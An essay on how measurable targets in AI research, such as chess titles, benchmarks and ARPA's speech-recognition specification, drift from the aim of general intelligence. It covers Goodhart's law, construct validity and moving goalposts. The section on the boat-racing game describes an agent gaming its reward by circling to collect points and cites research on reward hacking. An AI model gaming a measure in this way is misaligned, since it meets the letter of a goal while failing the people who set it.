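# How achievable targets in AI research drift from the aim of general intelligence

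## Aims, targets and the ways they come apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines that can do what people use their intelligence for. Since the 1950s, many AI researchers have wanted to build a machine with general intelligence, one that could take on almost any problem, as a person can. Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so researchers work towards targets they can check, such as beating a chess champion, winning a contest or raising a score on a fixed set of questions. Much of the field's history consists of these targets and of arguments about what meeting them showed.

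### The aim of 1955

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for funds to bring ten people to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months the following summer. They conjectured that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation was lukewarm and, by Judith Hertog's account in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, gave half of the $14,000 they wanted.

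The four proposers promised "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, but their joint statement includes no test for whether such an advance had been made. They acknowledged that their idea about language had never been formulated very precisely. They mention checking only in an item about the size of calculations, where they define a well-defined problem as one for which a mechanical test can tell whether a proposed answer is valid. The goal to "form abstractions and concepts" doesn't meet that definition, as an arithmetic puzzle would, because no mechanical test can tell whether a machine has achieved it.

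The problem is partly that people who share the general aim mean different things by it. In a 1971 textbook, Nils Nilsson defined the goal as building machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, according to a page of definitions at the University at Buffalo. This goal is much easier to check than the Dartmouth version, but it leaves open whether a machine that does the task has any of the intelligence a person would need for it.

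The usual name for the aim today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. Definitions still differ, and versions of the aim that sound alike can have very different forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, mainly uses AGI to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later.

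Breadth is also a problem, because general ability covers more tasks than anyone can list and a test can only sample them. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* with the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In a laboratory puzzle about which of two meals to eat first, the wrasse found the best solution faster than chimpanzees and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. The puzzle resembles what the fish does every day. Ranking animal intelligence on that one task would be absurd, and it isn't obvious how many more tasks would make the ranking reasonable.

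The *aim* is the ability or result that researchers, funders or the public want. A *target* is the checkable thing they adopt in its place. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A *milestone* is a stated achievement whose completion someone announces as a step towards the aim. For example, if the aim is a machine that understands English, a target might be a score of 90 per cent on a set of reading questions. The questions and their marking scheme are the benchmark, and the milestone announced in a press release would be "first system to read as well as a person".

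Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Every score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and attempts, so a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

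### Why pick a reachable target at all

Researchers have mostly good reasons for using achievable targets. A score lets a researcher change one part of a program and find out the same day whether the change helped. Two groups with rival methods can test both on the same questions instead of each describing its own successes. Even Saxon and colleagues, who are severe critics of today's benchmarks, accept that researchers need evaluation to guide their work and compare models. They also credit public contests on shared data with real advances in narrow problems such as speech recognition.

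Funding also draws researchers towards achievable targets. A foundation official may be unable to judge a theory of concept formation but can see whether an error rate fell. Saxon and colleagues observe that interest and investment follow when a research community believes that solving some benchmark is core progress towards general intelligence. Achievable targets also help morale, which papers on evaluation rarely discuss. An aim that may be decades off gives a doctoral student with only a few years nothing to finish, and a field in which nobody finishes anything will probably struggle to keep its people.

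Outside AI there is decent evidence that targets can change what organisations do. Bevan and Hamblin compared ambulance services in the countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the same target of reaching, within eight minutes, 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Only England counted the target towards a public "star rating" that embarrassed services which missed it, and only England's services met it. Services elsewhere missed it by wide margins. This target was close to the aim, since reaching dying patients quickly is a large part of what people want from an ambulance service, though a fast response does not guarantee that the patient lives. The targets of AI research are often much further from what people hope to learn from them.

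### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a clear case of a target diverging from its aim, in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems that play racing games.

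The agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon, turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the course, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal without achieving its purpose. When the stated goal is a reward, they also call it reward hacking or reward gaming. The agent worked well as an optimiser, because it got more of the points its designers had told it to get. Their mistake was to assume that it would score points by racing. That assumption presumably held, more or less, for human players, who tend to race when they play a racing game.

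*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, examines how far a reward that designers can measure can be relied on as a substitute for the one they want. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it may leave some choices to chance. If the agent can choose any possible policy, the pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same order, or if one function gives every policy the same score and so provides no guidance. This result depends on the unlimited choice of policies. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

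So a flawed measure can be safe as long as behaviour stays within bounds. Laidlaw (2025) builds on a similar idea in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. He defines reward hacking as an agent following a proxy outside the ordinary range of behaviour where the proxy works, and doing worse at the true objective as a result. His remedy is to let the agent pursue the proxy but keep it close to ordinary behaviour, a constraint the boat did not have.

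### From one agent to a research community

A whole research field may resemble the boat, with publications, prizes and grants in place of points. Evidence from universities gives this comparison some support. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes academics who manage their publication lists, fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, and bargain over promotion criteria. Some do this to survive in a demanding system. Managers do similar things to raise their institution's standing.

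AI researchers work under similar incentives. An academic who builds a benchmark earns credit when others cite and use it, as Saxon and colleagues point out, while a company mainly wants to show that its latest product beats the competition. Both can get what they want even if the benchmark doesn't measure the ability in its title.

The comparison fails at one important point, because a research community has the aim in mind as well as the target. It can see the gap between them, argue about it and choose another target. Nothing in the agent's training indicated that boats are supposed to finish races, so it had no way to notice that anything was wrong. The people watching it saw the problem at once, wrote it up and proposed alternatives, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people grade its runs.

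Seeing the gap is not enough to close it, though. Saxon and colleagues remark that the standard criticisms of language-model benchmarks are commonplace among the people who go on using them. Each has a reason to carry on, since rivals report the same scores and a careful new test takes far more work than a quick one. A field also differs from the boat in that it has many members, who do not all want the same thing. A charge of gaming only makes sense against a stated aim, so it helps to ask whose aim it was. An engineer who set out to build a good speech recogniser and built one has gamed nothing, even if a newspaper then described it as a machine that understands us.

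### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain held at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money (M1) and for a broad one (£M3) that also counts interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure for gauging monetary conditions. It also used the apparent stability as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank credit, which it did in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

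Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years broad money was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while the equation for narrow money still worked. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he generalized from this in what he calls a "jocular footnote", now known as *Goodhart's law*: when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse.

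People who cite the law often leave out two details. The first is that the British banks were not trying to hit a number for £M3. In Goodhart's view, much of the trouble came from the change of rules, which set the banks competing for large deposits. They offered such high interest that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the loan again, which increased broad money. A measure can therefore stop being reliable even when nobody is gaming it. The second is that £M3 remained informative. It surged before inflation did, and many British economists concluded that broad money was the thing to watch after all. The case supports little more than the claim that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target.

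The best-known version of the law is blunter and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of audit through British universities. FORRT's open-research glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, quotes her sentence, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin, and her example was examinations. The more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. Strathern thus extended the law from policy instruments to assessment, which includes AI benchmarks. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a related point about school tests in 1976, adding that teaching for the test also distorts the teaching.

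People who set a target may have their own reasons to ignore manipulation of it. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, the writer, evidently Goodhart himself, says that authorities often feel an incentive to show that they have met their targets. They may then tolerate manipulation they can plainly see so that they can claim success. This makes a community's ability to notice the gap between a target and its aim less reassuring, because the people best placed to see the gap sometimes have a success to announce.

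### An illustration in numbers

A small invented example shows what the law does to a score. Suppose that each system's score is the sum of two things:

score = ability + test-specific skill

Ability is what the researchers care about. Test-specific skill is whatever raises the score on this test and helps with nothing else, such as familiarity with the question format. In this example, the two are independent, and ability has a variance of 9 across systems. Skill has a variance of 1 before anyone trains for the test, and 16 once people train for it, some much harder than others.

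The two parts are independent, so their variances add. The correlation between score and ability is the square root of ability's share of the total variance. The best straight-line prediction of how far someone's ability is above average is their score's distance above average multiplied by that share.

| | Before training for the test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of skill | 1 | 16 |
| Variance of scores | 10 | 25 |
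| Ability's share of the variance | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of score with ability | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Predicted ability at 10 points above average | 9 above average | 3.6 above average |

For a score 10 points above average, a buyer who still uses the old rule will expect ability 9 points above average, but on average will get only 3.6. Some of that drop occurs because scores are now more spread out, so a score 10 points above average is less exceptional than before. An equally exceptional score would now be about 15.8 points above average, and even that predicts ability only 5.7 points above average.

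These figures don't show that the systems got worse, because they all concern differences from the average, and the average may have moved. If typical ability rose by 4 and typical skill by 10, the average score rose by 14, and the gain in ability is real. But the score has lost most of its power to show which systems have the ability, and the 14-point rise alone doesn't show how much of the gain is ability. The figures also assume, for convenience, that ability and skill are independent. Practising for a test may also build the ability, which would reduce the damage, or it may take time away from building the ability, which would increase it.

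### Two neighbouring ideas

The example assumes that everyone still wants ability and only misreads the scores, but people can also stop wanting ability. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials who follow rules as a means to some end come to treat following the rules as the end, which sociologists call *goal displacement*. Unlike Goodhart's law, goal displacement is about how people's aims change. Writers on management have a related term, surrogation, for the habit of mentally replacing a strategy with its metric. The Business of Government (2019) gives the example of a firm that wants to delight its customers and tracks this with survey scores, until its employees think the strategy is to get high survey scores. If this happened to a research field, nobody in it would feel that anything had gone wrong, because they would have come to care about the scores themselves.

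*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, and its standard statement is a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl about tests of qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, which have no single agreed yardstick to check a test against. In their account, the evidence for validity is indirect and comes from whether scores relate to other things in the ways that a theory of the quality predicts. Saxon and colleagues illustrate the problem with an exam on which a studious scholar and a sheet of paper with the answers on it would both get full marks.

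A lack of construct validity is a different problem from the one Goodhart's law describes, although people often conflate the two. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that used to work, whereas a benchmark can lack construct validity on the day of its release, before anyone has trained for it. New or secret questions help against training for the test, but a test that never measured the intended ability needs a different design. How many AI benchmarks have this flaw is an empirical question.

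### Goalposts that move both ways

"Moving the goalposts" in AI can mean either of two opposite things. The goal can shift towards what is achievable, when researchers who want general intelligence settle on something they can check and begin to speak as if it were the aim. It can also shift to a higher standard, when a machine meets the target and people then say that meeting it never showed intelligence. One example of the second kind is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The strength of this tendency is disputed.

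One kind of shift can be a response to the other. If a field has replaced a hard aim with an easy target, people who object once the target is met may only be asking for the original aim back. The boat is a case where such an objection was reasonable. The agent beat human players by 20 per cent on the benchmark's measure, and its designers replied that it had not really raced. This looks like raising the standard after a success, but nobody would call it unfair, because finishing the race had been the point from the start. It might seem unfair if they had said beforehand that they wanted only a high score, or if they had answered each new success with a demand that no one had heard before.

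Distinguishing a correction from an evasion therefore requires evidence, from before the target was met, of who claimed that meeting it would show general ability and how firmly they claimed it. Even that evidence may not settle a dispute, because the researcher who promised that a target would prove intelligence and the critic who later denies it are often different people, and neither is responsible for the other's claims.

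## Chess as a stand-in for intelligence, 1950 to 1997

For about forty years the most famous target in AI was the world chess championship. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on chess programming, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, in 1950, six years before the Dartmouth summer workshop. He admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with similar problems that mattered more. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones that would route telephone calls, translate languages and make logical deductions.

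Claude Shannon's 1950 paper "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules exactly define the allowed moves and the goal of checkmate. The game is not trivial, but it is not too difficult for a satisfactory solution either. Its separate squares and turns suit a digital computer. And people generally think that skilful chess requires thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines might think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

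Three of these reasons are about convenience and would hold even if chess had nothing to do with intelligence. Only the last connects chess to the aim of general intelligence, and it rests on a common opinion about how chess players think. Nobody had yet tested that opinion by building a machine that played well by some other method.

### How a computer chooses a move

In principle a computer could play perfect chess by listing every possible line of play through to a win, a loss or a draw, then working backwards to the best first move. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations for one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ lines of play in a game of 40 moves each. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, uses larger averages of 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a game. He gives the total, 38⁸⁴, as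 roughly 10¹³⁴, though it is about 5 × 10¹³². Even if every atom in the universe were a chess computer that had checked a million positions a second since the Big Bang, on his figures they would have checked only about 10⁹⁹ positions, far short of either total.

So a program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested a formula, or *evaluation function*, that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for certain pawn weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the opponent's total. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else.

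The program combines these estimates using a rule called *minimax*, which assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for it. Suppose the computer is playing White and has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two possible replies to each. Positive scores favour White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score afterwards | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 | +1 |
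| A | A2 | +3 | |
| B | B1 | −5 | −5 |
| B | B2 | +9 | |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth +1 to White and B is worth −5. White therefore plays A, even though only B offers a chance of winning a queen. To look further ahead, the program works back from the last positions it considers to the present one, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

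This takes very little knowledge of chess. The program needs the rules, to list the moves, and the evaluation function, to score the final positions. Ensmenger points out that the programmer needs real chess ability only for the evaluation function. Everything else is comparing numbers and would work the same way for draughts.

In the 1950s several researchers discovered alpha–beta pruning, which avoids much of the work. Once the program knows that A is worth +1 and that reply B1 reduces B to −5, it can skip B2, because Black would never let White do better than −5 after B. This skips only one of the four positions here, but in a real search it removes whole branches, and the program still chooses the same move.

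Shannon called a strategy *Type A* if it follows every line of play to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, so a program that evaluated a million positions a second, a very optimistic speed in 1950, would take more than 16 minutes per move. A fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, the program's scoring formula puts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Programmers call this the horizon effect because the trouble lies just beyond the last position the program examines.

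A *Type B* strategy searches selectively, following checks, captures and threats until the position has settled and dropping unpromising moves early. This is closer to how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the example Shannon reproduces, the master considered 44 positions.

Shannon preferred Type B mainly because he thought it would play better chess. Ensmenger takes this as a preference for machines that think as people do, which is only partly right, since Shannon ended by arguing that programmers should fit the strategy to the computer rather than design it "in our own image". Because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, he wrote, they should rely on brute calculation more than people do.

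### What tournaments rewarded

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon did want to imitate people. In a 1958 paper about their own chess program, which Ensmenger quotes, they valued such work as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". They thought a program had to make good moves for the right reasons.

They also expected a lot from success. Historians often repeat the sentence that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger credits it to a 1973 article by Simon and the psychologist William Chase, but other sources place it in the 1958 paper. The earlier date is more plausible, since that paper argued for chess as an AI problem. If the sentence did appear there, alongside a demand for the right reasons, a "successful chess machine" probably meant more than one that wins.

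Ensmenger argues that researchers dropped the aim of simulating thought because of the resources that came with chess. The game already had a standard notation, printed records of old games, books of openings and a worldwide network of tournaments. From the 1950s it also had numerical player ratings, first under the Harkness system and then under the Elo system. Programmers could test a change against recorded games and puzzles, enter a tournament and see their rating rise. In 1967 MIT's MacHack Six became the first program to beat a human in official tournament play. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ratings and prizes depended on whether a program won, regardless of why it chose its moves.

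Under these conditions Type A had large advantages. It was easy to write and hard to break, and one commercial program of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It also improved with each new generation of hardware. Ensmenger says its performance rose in proportion to computing power. This is true of the number of positions a program can examine, but the number of turns it can look ahead grows much more slowly, because each extra turn multiplies the work by about 30 before pruning. Still, faster hardware let researchers win more games without a new idea. After Chess 4.0, a program that used minimax with pruning, won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B.

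The winning programs combined Type A search with some features of Type B. Many kept searching until a position was quiet, as Shannon had recommended for Type B, and pruning discarded some branches. But neither technique requires a program to recognise, as a master does, which few moves deserve attention.

Steady progress in chess also helped AI as a whole. Researchers on language and deduction had nothing comparable to show, and many grants shrank in the 1970s. Ensmenger compares chess to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which geneticists adopted because it bred quickly and was easy to keep in a laboratory. Those geneticists concentrated on heredity and neglected embryology. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had made the same comparison in 1965, defending his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of AI. Ensmenger thinks that chess narrowed AI in a similar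 way but produced far less theory than the fruit fly did in genetics.

The history supports his account of the incentives. It is less clear that they caused the retreat from simulating thought, because programs modelled on human thinking also did badly where no tournament was involved. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critical paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, gives an example from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which used the kind of rules of thumb people use, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A program by Hao Wang that used no such rules proved all 52 in under five minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program did even worse, losing its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Tournaments may have sped up the retreat,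 but the simulations of the time were also not very good.

It is also unclear what people would have worked on without chess. By Ensmenger's own account, thousands of home-computer owners took up computer chess as a hobby from the late 1970s, and few of them would otherwise have worked on a theory of concepts. Psychologists continued to use chess to study human experts. Any goal displacement was among the people building programs to win.

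### Simon's ten years and Deep Blue

In a 1957 talk that Dreyfus quotes at length, Simon set a public deadline for a computer to win the world chess title. He claimed that machines already existed that "think, that learn and that create", and that in the foreseeable future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He then made four predictions. Within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music that a computer had written. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

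By the end of the ten years, the best result for a chess program was MacHack Six's first tournament win. A program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. On 11 May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in a match the year before.

Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. At that speed, Shannon's billion positions would have taken five seconds. Ensmenger gives its average search depth as six to eight moves in one passage and 17 to 18 turns, or about nine moves by each side, in another. IBM took the machine apart straight after the match and, in Ensmenger's view, never explained how it worked to researchers' satisfaction. The version that won had played only the six games of that match, all against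 one opponent, which was too few for a rating.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and added that he now realised it didn't. He thought Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to the 1997 victory, but he cites a 1996 article, so Hofstadter said it before the target was met. Hofstadter had taken the second option Shannon described in 1950, which was to narrow what counts as thinking. Writers on AI often cite such reactions as examples of the AI effect.

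John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers and a pioneer of computer chess, objected to the research, not to the game. In 1997 he compared it to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He had made a similar criticism nine years before Deep Blue won. In the abstract for a talk at a computer chess event, McCarthy (1988) wrote that the field had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science". He complained that too many people were looking for the fastest hardware and for programming tricks, and that most programs never led to a scientific article. Researchers also ignored an advantage of studying machines rather than human players: they can run a program again and see which positions it considered and how it scored each one.

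That criticism came more than eight years before Deep Blue's victory. It applies to Kronrod and Simon's aim of learning something general from chess, so a stronger program would not have answered it. IBM's secrecy suggests that competition made the problem worse, because a team that wants to win a match has good reason not to explain its methods to anyone who might use them.

### The first-step fallacy

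Simon's forecasts depended on reading early results as the start of a journey whose end was in sight. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, had seen colleagues do the same. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel recalls that rapid progress in the first year left many of them feeling that a working system was just around the corner. They had indeed solved many problems, but those were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus reported a similar course of early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing and problem solving, and he later credited Bar-Hillel with the name *first-step fallacy* for the reasoning behind the optimism. It can be set out like this:

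1. A machine can now do a simple version of a task.
2. The full task differs from the simple version only in degree, so more of the same kind of work will achieve it.
3. People will go on doing that work for as long as it takes.
4. Therefore a machine will eventually do the full task.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But it is a mistake to treat the early success as evidence for the whole argument, because it directly supports only the claim that a machine can do the simple version. It may not be evidence that the full task differs only in degree. Dreyfus traced the optimism of the 1960s to this assumption, that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are.

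The argument that early chess programs were a step toward the final goal holds if that goal was winning the world title. A 1956 program that beat a beginner on a reduced board and the machine that beat Kasparov both searched a tree of moves, and the later machine differed largely in having faster hardware, better pruning and better evaluation. Simon correctly predicted that a computer would win the title, but it took thirty years longer than he expected. The argument fails if the goal was a machine that can handle any problem a person can. Deep Blue's chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, and adding more of them would not have helped it translate a sentence.

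Nobody can use the fallacy to predict which projects will fail, because every project that succeeded also had a first step, and some early believers in those projects had no better evidence than Simon did. The fallacy shows only that an optimist needs a reason to think the remaining problems are like the ones already solved.

Dreyfus was also too quick to draw conclusions from a lack of progress. In 1965 he wrote that nine years of effort had only taken chess programs from playing poorly on a six-by-six board to playing poorly on a full one. Less than two years later, AI researchers arranged for him to play MacHack, and he lost. They publicized the loss in a newsletter headline, although, as Ensmenger says, it was irrelevant to his larger critique. Dreyfus had never claimed to play well, and he had separate arguments about how people sense what matters in a situation without checking everything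 in it. But a few years of poor results were weak evidence that programs would stay poor, and the few good years that supported Simon's view had been weak evidence too.

### A defence of blind search

Many commentators in 1997 said that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent because it only searched millions of lines of play "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed that it wasn't intelligent but thought this was a bad reason. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

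He argued that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons carry out tiny operations, none of which shows any understanding. So the lack of understanding in each of a computer's steps can't show that the whole computer lacks intelligence, because the same reasoning would show that brains lack it too.

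Some people objected that grandmasters don't examine 200 million lines a second. They were relying on what grandmasters notice themselves doing, and McDermott thought introspection a poor guide to thinking. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue did. But suppose much of their skill comes from comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied. The right comparison comes to mind without effort, and people call it insight. If a computer laboriously checked the same 10,000 positions and found the same move, people would call that blind too.

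McDermott also used flight as an analogy but drew the opposite lesson to Hofstadter's. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men largely agree about what the machine did, but they disagree about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to a particular way of getting it, which a chess match could not settle.

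McDermott's defence of Deep Blue answers the charge of blindness, but it doesn't support the hope that winning the chess title would show general intelligence. He considered breadth the essence of intelligence, and Deep Blue could neither recognise a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. He called it "a little bit" intelligent, about an incredibly narrow area. He also thought AI was right to advance through many small, unglamorous results without waiting for a grand theory. That is a fair defence of how researchers work from year to year, but it doesn't show that chess was a good area in which to seek those results.

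### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Ensmenger compared computer chess with research on real fruit flies, which had found new uses for the insect in the study of wild populations, and concluded that computer chess had "no such second act". Some researchers hoped for more from Go, a board game with so many possible moves that brute-force search is ineffective. When Ensmenger wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs.

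In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. It combined tree search with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values. The networks learned from human games and then from games the program played against itself, and they helped it choose promising moves and judge positions. The following year DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and no human games. The same learning method surpassed the leading programs in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess AlphaZero examined far fewer positions a second than the conventional program it beat. It searched selectively, as Shannon had wanted a Type B program to do, but it learned what to select without programmers having to write down what masters know.

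In 1950 Shannon suggested a higher-level program that would change the numbers in the evaluation function according to the results of past games, but he found the methods he could think of impractical. Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program in the 1950s that did learn, and it beat a former champion of Connecticut. The idea of a program that learns was therefore available throughout the decades when chess programmers relied on faster search.

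AlphaZero is strong evidence that work on games can produce more than better game players. It also gave chess the later importance to AI research that Ensmenger said it lacked. But part of his argument still holds, because the breakthrough came through Go, where brute-force search had failed. Chess had offered an easier way to win, and Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, could play nothing else. Even AlphaZero had to train separately for chess, shogi and Go, and all three have exact rules and a clear result, which were among the first things Shannon looked for when he chose chess.

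## Speech recognition and the funders' turn to scored tasks, 1966 to 2005

Chess researchers picked their own target, but in speech recognition a funder set a written target with numbers and a deadline. Before that, American military money for AI had come with few conditions for years. Most of it came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense (ARPA, later DARPA). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the leading laboratories could spend their first 10 to 15 years of ARPA support with essentially no need to produce immediate applications. At MIT, a project on shared computers spent about a third of its annual $2.3 million on AI, with few specific objectives.

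### Three attacks on open-ended research

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of American scientists chaired by John Pierce, an engineer who directed research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported on machine translation. The committee found that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost, and it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. American funding for the subject largely ended. Klinger observed in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing* that by the mid-1970s the translation problem had been replaced by "much narrower goals", such as letting people question a computer in something close to ordinary English.

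Pierce turned to speech in 1969 with "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal. He accused researchers of selling glamour to their sponsors and of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything. He wrote that such work had been "an experience, not an experiment". In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He approved of work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but not of the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots, which he thought had fallen far short of its promises. The council then cut its support for AI at most universities.

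Pierce's complaint matters most here because it was about evidence. If a researcher claims that a program understands speech but demonstrates it only on sentences he chose himself, a sponsor has no way to check the claim.

Some researchers were already reporting how well their programs performed. William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, a program that answered typed questions about the Apollo moon rocks. According to Nilsson's history of AI (2010), it was the first question-answering system with published performance data. It correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions geologists asked it at a 1971 conference. But when a user asked what a breccia was, LUNAR gave the catalogue number of a sample instead of explaining that a breccia is a rock made of broken fragments. Woods explained that LUNAR only found the things a phrase referred to and had no model of why the user was asking.

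### ARPA's specification

ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme began in 1971, so Lighthill had nothing to do with it. A study group under Allen Newell, one of the pioneers of computer chess, wrote the target. It wanted systems that could take in connected speech, with the words run together as people normally say them, and that the builders could demonstrate in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". The best-known result was Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University. These are the goals beside what Harpy achieved:

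| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Room | Quiet | Computer terminal room |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | Highly artificial syntax, highly constrained task | Requests for documents, with about 33 possible next words on average |
| Semantic error | Under 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
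| Computing, in million instructions per second of speech | About 300 | 28 |

The system made a semantic error when it misunderstood the request, whether or not it recognized every word correctly. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues counted an interpretation as correct if it produced the same database query as a perfect transcript would.

The study group had fixed most of the task's difficulty in advance, but it set no figure for how much the grammar could restrict the choice of the next word. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, recognition is far easier if the grammar allows only 33 words to come next than if it allows all 1,000.

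### How Harpy worked

Harpy's builders put nearly all the information it used into one large network before it processed any speech. They started with a grammar that defined the permitted sentences. In a toy version, "please" can be followed by "help" or "show", and "help" by "me" or "us". A program turned the grammar into a map of words, replaced each word with its possible pronunciations, and adjusted for the way neighbouring words blur together. Each path through the resulting network represented one permitted way of pronouncing a permitted sentence. The full network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile.

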